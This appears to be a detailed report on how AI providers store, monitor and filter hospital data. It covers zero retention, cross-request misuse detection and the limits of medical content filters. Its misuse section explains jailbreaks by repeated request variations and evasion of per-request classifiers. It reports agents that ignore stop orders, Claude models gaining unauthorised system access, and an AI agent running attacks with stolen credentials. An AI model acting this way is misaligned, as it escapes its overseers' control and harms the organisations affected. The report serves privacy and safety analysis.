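OpenAI stores more data by default when a hospital uses its models directly rather than through Azure. It creates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use, and these may contain prompts and completions. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

Approved customers can choose modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). Both keep the customer's content out of the abuse monitoring logs, with a rare exception for images and files. They differ in what OpenAI saves for other purposes. OpenAI's Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the hospital's software turns storage off in the request. Under modified abuse monitoring, if a programmer forgets that setting, OpenAI keeps patient notes for at least that long. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats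 every Responses API request as if storage were turned off.

Even with ZDR, OpenAI keeps uploaded files and batches of requests until the customer deletes them. It may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Administrators can turn the privacy settings off for a single project, so the hospital should check every project that handles PHI.

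OpenAI also keeps a record of what its classifiers found. Under its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), it may keep classifier types, dates, counts and confidence scores indefinitely, as long as they contain no customer text or summary of it. OpenAI could therefore know for years that a hospital's account set off a self-harm classifier 4,000 times in one month, without having any record of what the patients said. If these records point to persistent or serious violations, OpenAI may withdraw its approval, and the hospital must then stop sending PHI.

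Images are an exception to both settings. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even under ZDR. This matters little for text notes, but a child-protection clinic that sends examination photographs should assume that OpenAI's staff may look at some of them.

OpenAI can also suspend either setting for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It gives written notice first, and may then keep and read content its classifiers flag.

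#### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes two arrangements for hospitals, zero data retention (ZDR) and "HIPAA readiness". Under HIPAA readiness, the hospital signs a business associate agreement, and Anthropic may store data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic presents HIPAA readiness as the option for organisations that handle protected health information, and says they do not also need ZDR.

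HIPAA readiness does more to prevent mistakes than zero data retention (ZDR), although ZDR's name makes it sound safer. Suppose a research group submits 10,000 notes as a batch. Neither arrangement covers batch data, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days. Under ZDR the request goes through without a warning and Anthropic keeps the notes for that period, while under HIPAA readiness the service rejects the request with an error. An administrator also cannot turn HIPAA readiness off once it is on.

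Neither arrangement covers flagged content. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the prompts and completions for up to two years. Anthropic does not specify in the same document who may read them. This exception could matter more than the general rule for a psychiatric hospital, because its most sensitive notes are also the most likely to trigger a classifier. Even under ZDR, Anthropic could keep a flagged overdose note far longer than the 30 days OpenAI normally keeps content without ZDR.

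Hospitals can also buy Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft's Foundry, the platform that carries OpenAI's models on Azure. Anthropic processes the data there, so its retention rules apply even if the hospital has Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring. If a hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data under its own rules.

#### Google and Amazon

At Google, whether staff may read prompts depends mainly on the type of contract. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It stores them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. This applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms, and customers with a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from the logging by default.

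A large hospital group may well have such an agreement. A university laboratory that opened an account online probably doesn't, even if it works with the same patients' records. Under an earlier version of Google's documentation, customers could request an opt-out from the logging, but the November 2026 version no longer mentions one for standard models.

The exemption alone does not produce zero retention. Customers of Google's platform for hosted models, formerly called Vertex AI, must take several separate steps to achieve it, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*. One is to disable caching. In documentation from October 2025, Google Cloud stated that its Gemini models cached inputs for up to 24 hours by default.

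Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has the most restrictive default for its own staff's access. Its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Bedrock does not store prompts or completions and that people have no access to them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now lists exceptions. For OpenAI's models, except those anyone can download, AWS keeps text that the classifiers flag for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR). AWS may also store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

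If a hospital lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, AWS stores any retained text in the region that handled the request, whereas Microsoft keeps its review store in the customer's chosen geography. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account and may suspend access if nobody answers. That address should belong to a team, since a researcher who opened the account may have left.

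The table summarises the providers' documentation as of November 2026. Microsoft last revised its privacy page in October 2025. The table leaves out the separate retention rules that several providers apply to their most capable models.

| Provider | What it may keep by default to detect misuse | What a hospital can obtain | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | Prompts and completions for human review; no period stated | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval | Automated review; limits on access; data saved by some features |
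| OpenAI | Logs of all use, for up to 30 days | Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, with approval | Classifier metadata, indefinitely; images flagged as possible child abuse; data saved by some features |
| Anthropic | Flagged prompts and completions, for up to two years | HIPAA readiness or ZDR | The same flagged content, for up to two years |
| Google Cloud | Prompts under investigation, for up to 90 days | Exemption under a Master Agreement | Cached inputs, unless the customer disables caching |
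| AWS (Bedrock) | Nothing for most models; flagged text for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models | ZDR for those OpenAI models, if eligible | Automated detection; review of images flagged as possible child abuse |

A hospital comparing providers would do better to ask each one what happens to notes that its classifiers flag, because those are the notes the provider's staff are most likely to read. Comparing providers only by whether they offer "zero data retention" would miss most of these differences.

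### Research records that are already de-identified

Researchers who use MIMIC must follow a stricter rule than HIPAA's. Properly de-identified records are not PHI under HIPAA, so HIPAA would not stop a provider's staff from reading them.

The restriction comes from the PhysioNet licence, which bars sharing the data and limits its use to scientific research. Researchers must also report any passage that might identify a person or institution, so PhysioNet evidently accepts that some identifying details may remain. The MIMIC website says that the records still describe patients' care in detail and that researchers must take a training course before they apply. A BAA with the provider does not satisfy these terms, because it covers duties under HIPAA and the licence is a separate agreement.

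In April 2023, PhysioNet told researchers that they could not send the data to OpenAI's own service or to ChatGPT. It suggested Azure, Bedrock, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude instead. For Azure, it also gave researchers two reasons to cite when applying to opt out of human review. One was that the data were sensitive and that harmful outputs or misuse were unlikely. The other was that the data use agreement gave researchers no right to let Microsoft process the data for abuse detection.

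The second reason no longer matches what Microsoft offers. Modified abuse monitoring ends storage and human review, but Microsoft may still process the data automatically to detect abuse. Microsoft could approve a researcher's request made for that reason today and still process the data this way.

PhysioNet made zero retention a requirement in September 2025. It warns that a service advertised as zero-retention may still retain data through internal logging or caching. It tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify, and it no longer recommends any platform.

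Read strictly, this requirement would exclude many of the arrangements in the table, because a 24-hour cache and a two-year store of flagged text are both forms of retention. PhysioNet does not say which exceptions, if any, it would accept. It strongly prefers locally run models, for which the question does not arise.

#### What researchers report about compliance

*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about hospital databases, including MIMIC, by having GPT-4 write and correct code. The code ran locally, but its results went back to the model on Azure. The researchers said they had opted out of human review by submitting Microsoft's form, and that this prevented Microsoft from accessing and processing patient information "for any purpose".

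That claim is too broad. Microsoft's computers had to process whatever the researchers sent for GPT-4 to answer. The opt-out concerned storage and human review. Shi and colleagues may have relied on Microsoft's older wording, which described approved customers as having abuse monitoring "off", and their experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Repeating their claim today would also overlook the automated review that Microsoft has since added.

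*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* was more exact, because it described the setting only as ending human review. The Illinois team also mentioned a BAA between its university and Microsoft, although the licence was the more relevant agreement for de-identified data.

The team's software used the Responses API, which can save message history on Azure, and its ethics statement does not mention whether the team turned that storage off. If the team left it on, Azure may have retained MIMIC text even though no reviewer could read it. The statement cites 2023 guidance in which PhysioNet asked Azure users only to opt out of human review. Under the 2025 rule, the storage setting matters too.

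Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, addressed the newer rule by stating that they had confirmed zero data retention on both Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, with no training on the data and no human review. They tested 13 models on 614 questions about 104 MIMIC radiology reports, under four sets of instructions. The test produced 31,928 answers, so each report went to a provider about 300 times on average.

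The statement about Bedrock matches what AWS publishes. Anyone can download the two OpenAI models in the study, and AWS exempts those models from its 30-day storage. None of the other models is on AWS's list of exceptions to zero retention. The statement about Google is harder to check because zero retention there depends on the researchers' contract and on whether they disabled caching. Sinha and McDonald do not describe how they confirmed either.

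A compliance statement would be easier to check if it named the setting, the date the researchers verified it and any feature they used that stores text. For work on Azure, it could also report the "ContentLogging" value, which would be more informative than the fact that someone filled in a form. Neither *EHRAgent* nor the Illinois paper gives that value in its ethics statement.

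## Misuse spread over many requests, and attempts to detect it without reading records

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The provider discards the text once the model has answered, so it can't compare a new request with what the same account sent an hour or a month earlier. This makes no difference for most clinical work. But some misuse consists of many requests that look harmless one at a time, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI decided they needed a way to detect such misuse of their most capable models.

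### What the provider loses along with the text

Misuse is hardest to detect when someone asks for harmful help in pieces, perhaps over several days or from several accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from OpenAI in which each request looks like ordinary research and only the whole set suggests an attempted cyberattack. Safety signals don't help here because the classifiers may grade every piece as safe, leaving the provider with only those grades and no text to reread.

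Repeated probing is easier to notice. An attacker sends version after version of a forbidden request until one gets through, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites a technique that uses hundreds of slight variations. If each version has a chance *p* of passing, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of *n* versions passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

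If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5% (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is about 92%. Nearly all the attempts still fail, and each failure can leave a label, so a provider that keeps only label counts could notice the burst of failures. It could not see what the successful request produced, or easily distinguish the attacker's requests from those of a busy psychiatric ward.

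Stolen credentials are a different problem, because the account is legitimate. Software usually proves that it belongs to a customer by sending an API key, which works like a password, and the provider can't tell from a valid key who is using it. Heavy traffic at night or from another country may reveal a thief without anyone reading the text. A thief who keeps to the hospital's usual hours and volume might be detectable only from the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials, and that it finds such misuse hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

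An agent can depart from its instructions during a long task without anyone intending harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. If the order to stop and the later action reach the classifiers in separate requests, neither looks wrong on its own. On a ward, an agent drafting one patient's summary might open her brother's record to fill a gap in the family history, and each lookup would resemble normal clinical work. The risk also exists outside hospitals, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

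These kinds of misuse can occur together. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented that September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

### A hospital account with relaxed settings

Suppose Microsoft has approved a research group's study of self-harm in psychiatric notes. The group has its content filter in annotate-only mode and has modified abuse monitoring, so the filter blocks nothing and no Microsoft employee reads the notes. Microsoft approved these settings for the study, but they apply to anything anyone sends through the deployment.

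A member of the group could use the deployment to search a neighbour's psychiatric history, or to write threatening messages that the default filter would block. Losing human review matters more for the threats, because a Microsoft reviewer would probably recognise them as abuse but would not know that the neighbour was outside the study. Only the hospital can check that, by comparing its logs with its list of study patients.

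Researchers often share code, which leaks any key left in it. Anyone who finds the key can use the model with the relaxed filter. The hospital pays for that use, receives any warning about it and may lose access to the service. Because the model is stateless, the key doesn't give access to notes the group sent earlier, but it might give access to files or conversations the service has saved.

Thieves want this kind of access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using customers' exposed credentials to break into its Azure AI service, then reselling the access to people who made harmful images. Hospital staff also misuse records their jobs let them open. In 2023, HHS announced a $240,000 settlement with Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, where 23 emergency department security guards had looked at the records of 419 people without a work reason.

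The hospital case involved no language model, and Microsoft's lawsuit concerned image generation rather than patient records, so neither can show how often similar misuse happens on clinical accounts with monitoring off. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because a provider that stores no text is less likely to discover it.

The hospital can limit the damage before adding a monitoring system. It can give the self-harm study its own deployment and key, accept requests only from the hospital's network, replace the key regularly and close the deployment when the study ends. A thief with another project's key is then still subject to the default filter, and the study's key does not work outside the hospital's network.

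### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of all prompts and completions for what it calls Mythos-class models. The first two, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, share the same underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly for cyber attacks and biology. The rule changed little for customers whose data Anthropic already kept. It was aimed at organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to accept retention or stay with other Claude models.

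Anthropic argued that the new models were capable enough to justify caution, and that its classifiers could detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together. It said its staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

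These controls are tighter than those many hospitals apply to their own records, but they didn't satisfy regulated customers. According to Anthropic, customers generally accepted the security argument but objected to giving another company custody of their data, which would require them to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see legal papers or drug-safety reports. They agreed that a person should check what the software flags, but wanted that person to be one of their own employees.

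On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding misuse across requests while keeping ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted PSP with Anthropic's rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), together with Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, some of them in healthcare, but the ones it names are mostly banks, payment companies and software firms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group worked with the company for months on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person might look at the data. Both new systems depend on the customer to investigate alerts.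 Large banks have security teams that do this every day, but a small hospital may not.

#### What the rule requires now

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still requires data retention for at least 30 days by default for six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Eligible customers may use the three Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications until they move to EFS. This arrangement is temporary, Anthropic can withdraw it, and it does not cover Mythos. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates what Anthropic changed.

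A hospital's choice of model also determines which contract applies. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* allows a hospital using the company's HIPAA-ready API to send PHI to Fable with standard retention. A hospital using the ordinary API can send PHI only with zero data retention (ZDR), and its requests to Fable normally return an error.

If a research group wants the newest model, an administrator can clear the error by switching one workspace from ZDR to standard retention. Requests then go through even though the BAA no longer covers that workspace. The group must not send PHI through it. Anthropic's BAA also doesn't apply if the hospital buys Claude from another cloud company. If Anthropic offers a hospital temporary ZDR on Fable, the hospital should ask for written confirmation that the BAA covers this arrangement.

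Many hospitals can avoid the question because the rule doesn't change the terms for any other Claude model. Writing a discharge summary probably doesn't require a model that Anthropic restricts because of its skill at cyber attacks.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

If the hospital sends the overdose note to Fable with EFS turned on, the model writes its summary and the real-time classifiers check the request as usual. The prompt and completion then go into cloud storage that the hospital rents and controls. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after that transfer. The hospital encrypts the stored text with its own keys, decides who may open it and logs access.

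Automated systems then search a rolling window of this stored traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts. Anthropic runs these systems for customers who buy from it directly. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs them, and the data stay within that company's environment.

If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or completions. The hospital's security team collects the report from its storage or through an API, and can add it to the system that gathers its other security alerts. The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). In that response, the hospital can explain that the overdose notes came from a psychiatric ward. Anthropic's announcement describes no separate appeals procedure.

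These protections apply only if the hospital selects them. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a hospital that sets up the storage should check that it has also selected automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the hospital for storing and reading the data.

Anthropic says the software looks for things such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's examples don't include staff who look up a neighbour's record. EFS might therefore catch the thief with the leaked key but miss the curious researcher, whose requests contain nothing that Anthropic would regard as dangerous.

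EFS is in public beta, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers on 23 November 2026. Customers of Microsoft's Foundry have to wait for a later release.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's design is similar, but OpenAI has been more explicit about what it receives. With ZDR and PSP together, the prompt and completion stay in storage that the hospital controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI, rather than the hospital, would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of those keys.

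Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, but none of the text, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital, as the customer, receives the full alert and investigates using the records in its own systems. The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse still applies, because US law requires OpenAI to report such material.

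A hospital that disagrees with OpenAI's decision can appeal and choose to share relevant information. But the best evidence that an alert was false may be the patient's note, which the hospital adopted PSP to protect. The hospital could instead describe the project, or remove identifiers from a few examples before sending them. Researchers bound by the MIMIC licence would have to rely on a description.

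OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September 2026 and publish a technical white paper then. It now lists PSP among its data settings and refers customers to a white paper and a set-up guide, but it doesn't describe PSP as generally available. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that PSP is only for eligible API and enterprise customers, so it doesn't cover a doctor who pastes a note into a personal ChatGPT account.

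### OpenAI's two fallback settings

When OpenAI suspends ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for a hospital's use of a particular model, it has two settings it can use instead.

Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", the company keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can examine the logs, but OpenAI's staff may not read them unless the law requires it. For at least one service, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. An ordinary discharge note could therefore end up in the logs even if no classifier flagged it.

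Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for severe risks, allows people to review flagged content. It does not change how unflagged text is handled, so it may involve less storage than Private Retention. However, it exposes more content to human reviewers, so it is the greater threat to confidentiality for a psychiatric service.

The table compares these settings with the two new systems and with Anthropic's default.

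| Setting | Where the text is kept | Who controls the keys | Can the provider's staff read flagged text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Covered Models | With Anthropic, or in the customer's environment on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Eligible customers can add their own | Yes, if flagged for potential serious harm |
| EFS, with all its options on | The customer's cloud storage | The customer | No |
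| ZDR with PSP | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer | No, unless the customer shares it |
| Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | Not stated in OpenAI's data settings | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for flagged text | Not stated in OpenAI's data settings | Yes |

OpenAI allows PHI under both fallback settings if the hospital has signed OpenAI's BAA and OpenAI has set up the account accordingly, but only for certain services. These include the main text services but not audio transcription. A clinic that uses OpenAI to transcribe recorded appointments and summarise the transcripts could still use it for the summaries but not for the transcription. The change would also matter to researchers who use MIMIC, because PhysioNet requires zero retention and both fallbacks retain text. A research group should therefore decide in advance who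 will read OpenAI's notice and stop the work if necessary.

### Does it matter if only software reads the text?

Both companies stress that their employees don't see customers' content, but their software processes it, even when the hospital holds the encryption keys. The Stack points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

If the objection is that no provider's software should ever read a patient's note, it would also rule out the model, which is the provider's software and must read a note to summarise it. The new systems add a second reading, days or weeks later, and a stored copy that makes it possible. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider's service would keep the prompt about the overdose for a day at most, apart from the stated exceptions. Under EFS or PSP, the provider's promise of zero retention is accurate only because the hospital keeps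 the prompt instead, in a cloud account, for as long as the monitoring needs it. During that time an intruder could steal it or a court could demand it.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. He thinks OpenAI's design is feasible, since security companies have long worked with signals derived from data, and that the hard part is verifying it.

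The reply that no employee reads the text is still a strong one. The guards at Yakima misused records because they were interested in other people. Software has no such interest, and a label such as "cyber, high" contains nothing about a patient. Automated reading is clearly better for the woman's privacy than having a reviewer open the overdose note and see her name.

Monitoring software that is meant to send out only a label could send out more because of a fault, and an attacker who took control of it might reach the text of many customers. The provider could also change what the software looks for without the hospital knowing, because a hospital can read the provider's promise but can't normally inspect the program.

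Technical methods may narrow this gap. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that methods such as confidential computing and remote attestation offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because evidence about one version of a program doesn't apply to the next. OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither method, so a hospital considering PSP should ask whether it uses them.

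Hospital staff also end up reading records. In Gogia's view, zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital has 100,000 sessions a month and five involve misuse. If the software catches four of the five and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, the security team receives about 104 cases, of which 100 are false alarms. Misuse is probably rare in any hospital, and when it is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. To clear them, someone has to open transcripts that may contain psychiatric histories. That person should have training in patient confidentiality and should not belong to the project under investigation, because a project member could dismiss the alerts.

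If a hospital holds the keys and its key service logs each use, the hospital can also see when the monitoring software decrypted the stored notes, and can withdraw the key if the pattern looks wrong. The log won't show what the software did with the notes afterward.

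## Unsafe medical output, and how much of it content filters would catch

The content filter checks the model's answers as well as the hospital's prompts, so turning it off removes a check on the answers too. How much protection the hospital loses depends on what can go wrong in those answers. The table sorts unsafe medical output into six kinds, with invented examples.

| Kind of unsafe output | Example | Do the filter's harm categories cover it? | Separate controls |
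|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | A method of suicide | Yes, if the text is explicit enough | Model refusal |
| Wrong clinical advice | A weekly drug, to take daily | No | Checks against rules the customer supplies |
| Invented or omitted facts | A summary that leaves out the overdose | No | Groundedness checks, for invented facts only |
| Biased statements | Doubt about a patient's pain because of her race | Only open hostility | None specific to bias |
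| Another patient's details | Her brother's diagnosis in her letter | No | Personal-information filters, which can't tell whose details they find |
| Output altered by hidden instructions | A summary that omits a tumour | No | Attack detection on incoming text |

The large providers have similar harm categories. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the model. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026), a set of 44 synthetic cases by a hospital internist in Turkey, sorts medical AI errors into types such as missed urgent escalation, unsafe remote dosing, false reassurance at discharge and fabricated evidence. None of the three providers has a harm category for any of these errors.

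### Why a wrong dose passes and a true account does not

Methotrexate is an arthritis drug that patients usually take once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If the model writes, "Please take your methotrexate once a day with breakfast," the sentence falls under none of Azure's four harm categories. But a doctor's accurate, detailed account of a rape meets Microsoft's definition of high severity.

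A stricter filter threshold would not help, because the same sentence can be right for one patient and dangerous for another. "Take two tablets twice a day" may suit a patient with healthy kidneys and poison one whose kidneys are failing. A classifier that scores only the answer would give it the same score in both cases. To distinguish the cases, it would need the patient's record and some information about the drug.

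*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* offers a rough test of this by running three general moderation models on 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality therapy conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the material as unsafe, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Even if every flag had fallen on a low-quality conversation, these two models would have passed nearly all of the low-quality ones. Low-quality therapy isn't always dangerous, so the researchers would not expect a safety model to flag all of it, but the models don't measure quality.

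Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, and about 90% of its flags fell under "specialized advice", a category that counts medical advice as unsafe in itself. A hospital tool that gives medical advice would trigger it constantly. General models also misclassify harmless questions. In *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, OpenAI's moderation model classified a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel as "violence".

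### Requests for harmful instructions

Of the kinds of unsafe medical output, the filter has the best chance of catching harmful instructions. The best-known test of whether medical models provide them is MedSafetyBench, which Han and colleagues published in 2024. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model complies with harmful medical requests. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a paper on a medical model, uses it to test resistance to deliberate misuse and uses a different data set to test for unsafe doses and dangerous drug combinations. A good score on MedSafetyBench is therefore not evidence that a model gets doses right.

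A newer benchmark, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also measures the effect of adding a filter. The researchers wrote 1,100 harmful medical queries in ten categories, including covert poisoning, lethal overdose and drug-assisted sexual assault. About 40% use a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. The researchers put the queries to 15 models, and an automated judge decided whether each answer contained unsafe content. The judge agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on a sample of 200.

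Among the models that Li and colleagues accessed through the developers' services, 0.2% of GPT-5.3's answers were unsafe, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok-4.3. Smaller models that anyone can download varied far more. The researchers then repeated the test on five of these smaller models with a filter that screened each query before the model received it. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the five.

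| Model | No filter | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model | 61.8% | 34.0% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's moderation model made no difference to the safest of the four models, because that model already refused nearly everything the filter caught, but it nearly halved the unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM. How much removing a filter increases unsafe answers therefore depends heavily on the model, and a hospital that changes its model should test again. It shouldn't assume that a medical model is safer, because one medical version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the queries, compared with 1.6% for the general model it came from.

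Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries, but also 7.4% of 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam (the paper's appendix gives 6.4%). OpenAI's model blocked only 46% of the harmful queries and almost none of the harmless ones. Exam questions are probably milder than psychiatric notes, so either filter could block a larger share of the text from a real ward.

Li and colleagues also scored answers for "safe helpfulness", which means withholding the harmful detail but still giving useful guidance. Llama 3.1 scored 96.2% on its own and 1.3% with Llama Guard as a filter. The unfiltered model could refuse to name a lethal dose and still tell the person where to get help, but with the filter the person got a standard refusal. The unfiltered answer would usually be safer for a suicidal patient, provided the model is good at refusing.

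### When a patient's risk of suicide grows during a conversation

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight fictional conversations in which a user's suicide risk rose over five messages. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on each conversation in July and August 2026, giving 24 combinations. A chatbot passed if it directed the user to suitable real-world help by a deadline that experts had set, without a major safety error.

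The chatbots passed in 12 of 24 cases in ordinary back-and-forth conversation. They passed in 21 when the researchers put all the user's messages so far into one new prompt, with an instruction to consider everything, and in 10 when they received each message without the earlier ones. The gap between ordinary conversation and the combined prompt was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT. The study's eight storylines are too few to give a reliable failure rate for any one product.

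A content filter could do little about most of these failures. A kind reply that never asks whether the user is safe contains nothing to block, and the filter can't add the missing question. Azure's filter also checks only the latest user message for the harm categories, so it may miss a danger that becomes clear only over several messages. If it detected the danger and blocked the message, the patient would get an error when they most needed help, unless the hospital's software showed crisis information instead.

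Blank answers can also do harm, but a filter isn't always the cause. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harm through omission, gave models the same problems in a doctor's words and in a layperson's. GPT-5.2 returned nothing for 73 of 220 prompts in the doctor's words and for none in the layperson's. In a scenario about a patient rationing insulin, nine of the ten answers to the doctor were blank. The researchers' software labelled nearly all the blanks as filtered, but every answer with that label had also reached the length limit. The researchers had not saved the provider's stated reason, so they could not tell which explanation was right. A hospital can tell the two apart by saving that reason with each answer.

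### Errors in advice and summaries

Most unsafe medical output is probably ordinary error. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 31 models on 100 real cases that family doctors had referred to specialists. The evaluation found potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases. The models' scores on medical knowledge tests correlated only moderately with their safety.

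The setting also affects the rate. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), a panel of models rated 13.4% of one model's answers about clinical cases as critically harmful, but only 2.9% of its answers to questions from the PubMedQA benchmark. Scores varied widely between judges. One judge's score for social harm was about twice the panel's average, and another's score for harm from misinformation was 40% of the average. The figures are therefore better for comparing tasks than for estimating how many patients would be harmed.

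For the woman's discharge summary, invented and omitted facts matter most. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from an experiment on model-written notes. The model invented facts in 1.47% of the sentences, and its omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

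These rates look small until one counts the sentences in a document. If a summary has 20 sentences and errors fall independently, then:

chance of at least one invention = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

The rate of serious inventions alone is about 0.65% per sentence, so about 12% of summaries would contain one. Errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, which would lower both figures.

Error rates differ greatly between tasks and models. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 real emergency visits and found invented details and omissions, most with a low potential for harm. Small models in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* invented details in 23–25% of summaries of stroke procedures, often naming the wrong side of the body or the wrong blood vessel. In *Comparing artificial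 intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated family-practice records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

A general content filter would pass nearly all of these errors, because it screens for harmful content such as violence, not for mistakes such as "left" in place of "right". Groundedness checks are better suited to catching them, since they compare an answer with its source. Microsoft offers such a check as a preview, but only for answers that the software displays as the model writes them, and only in four regions in the United States, France and Canada. It is off by default, and the hospital's software has to mark which part of the prompt is the source document. Amazon sells a similar check, and another that tests answers against logical rules.

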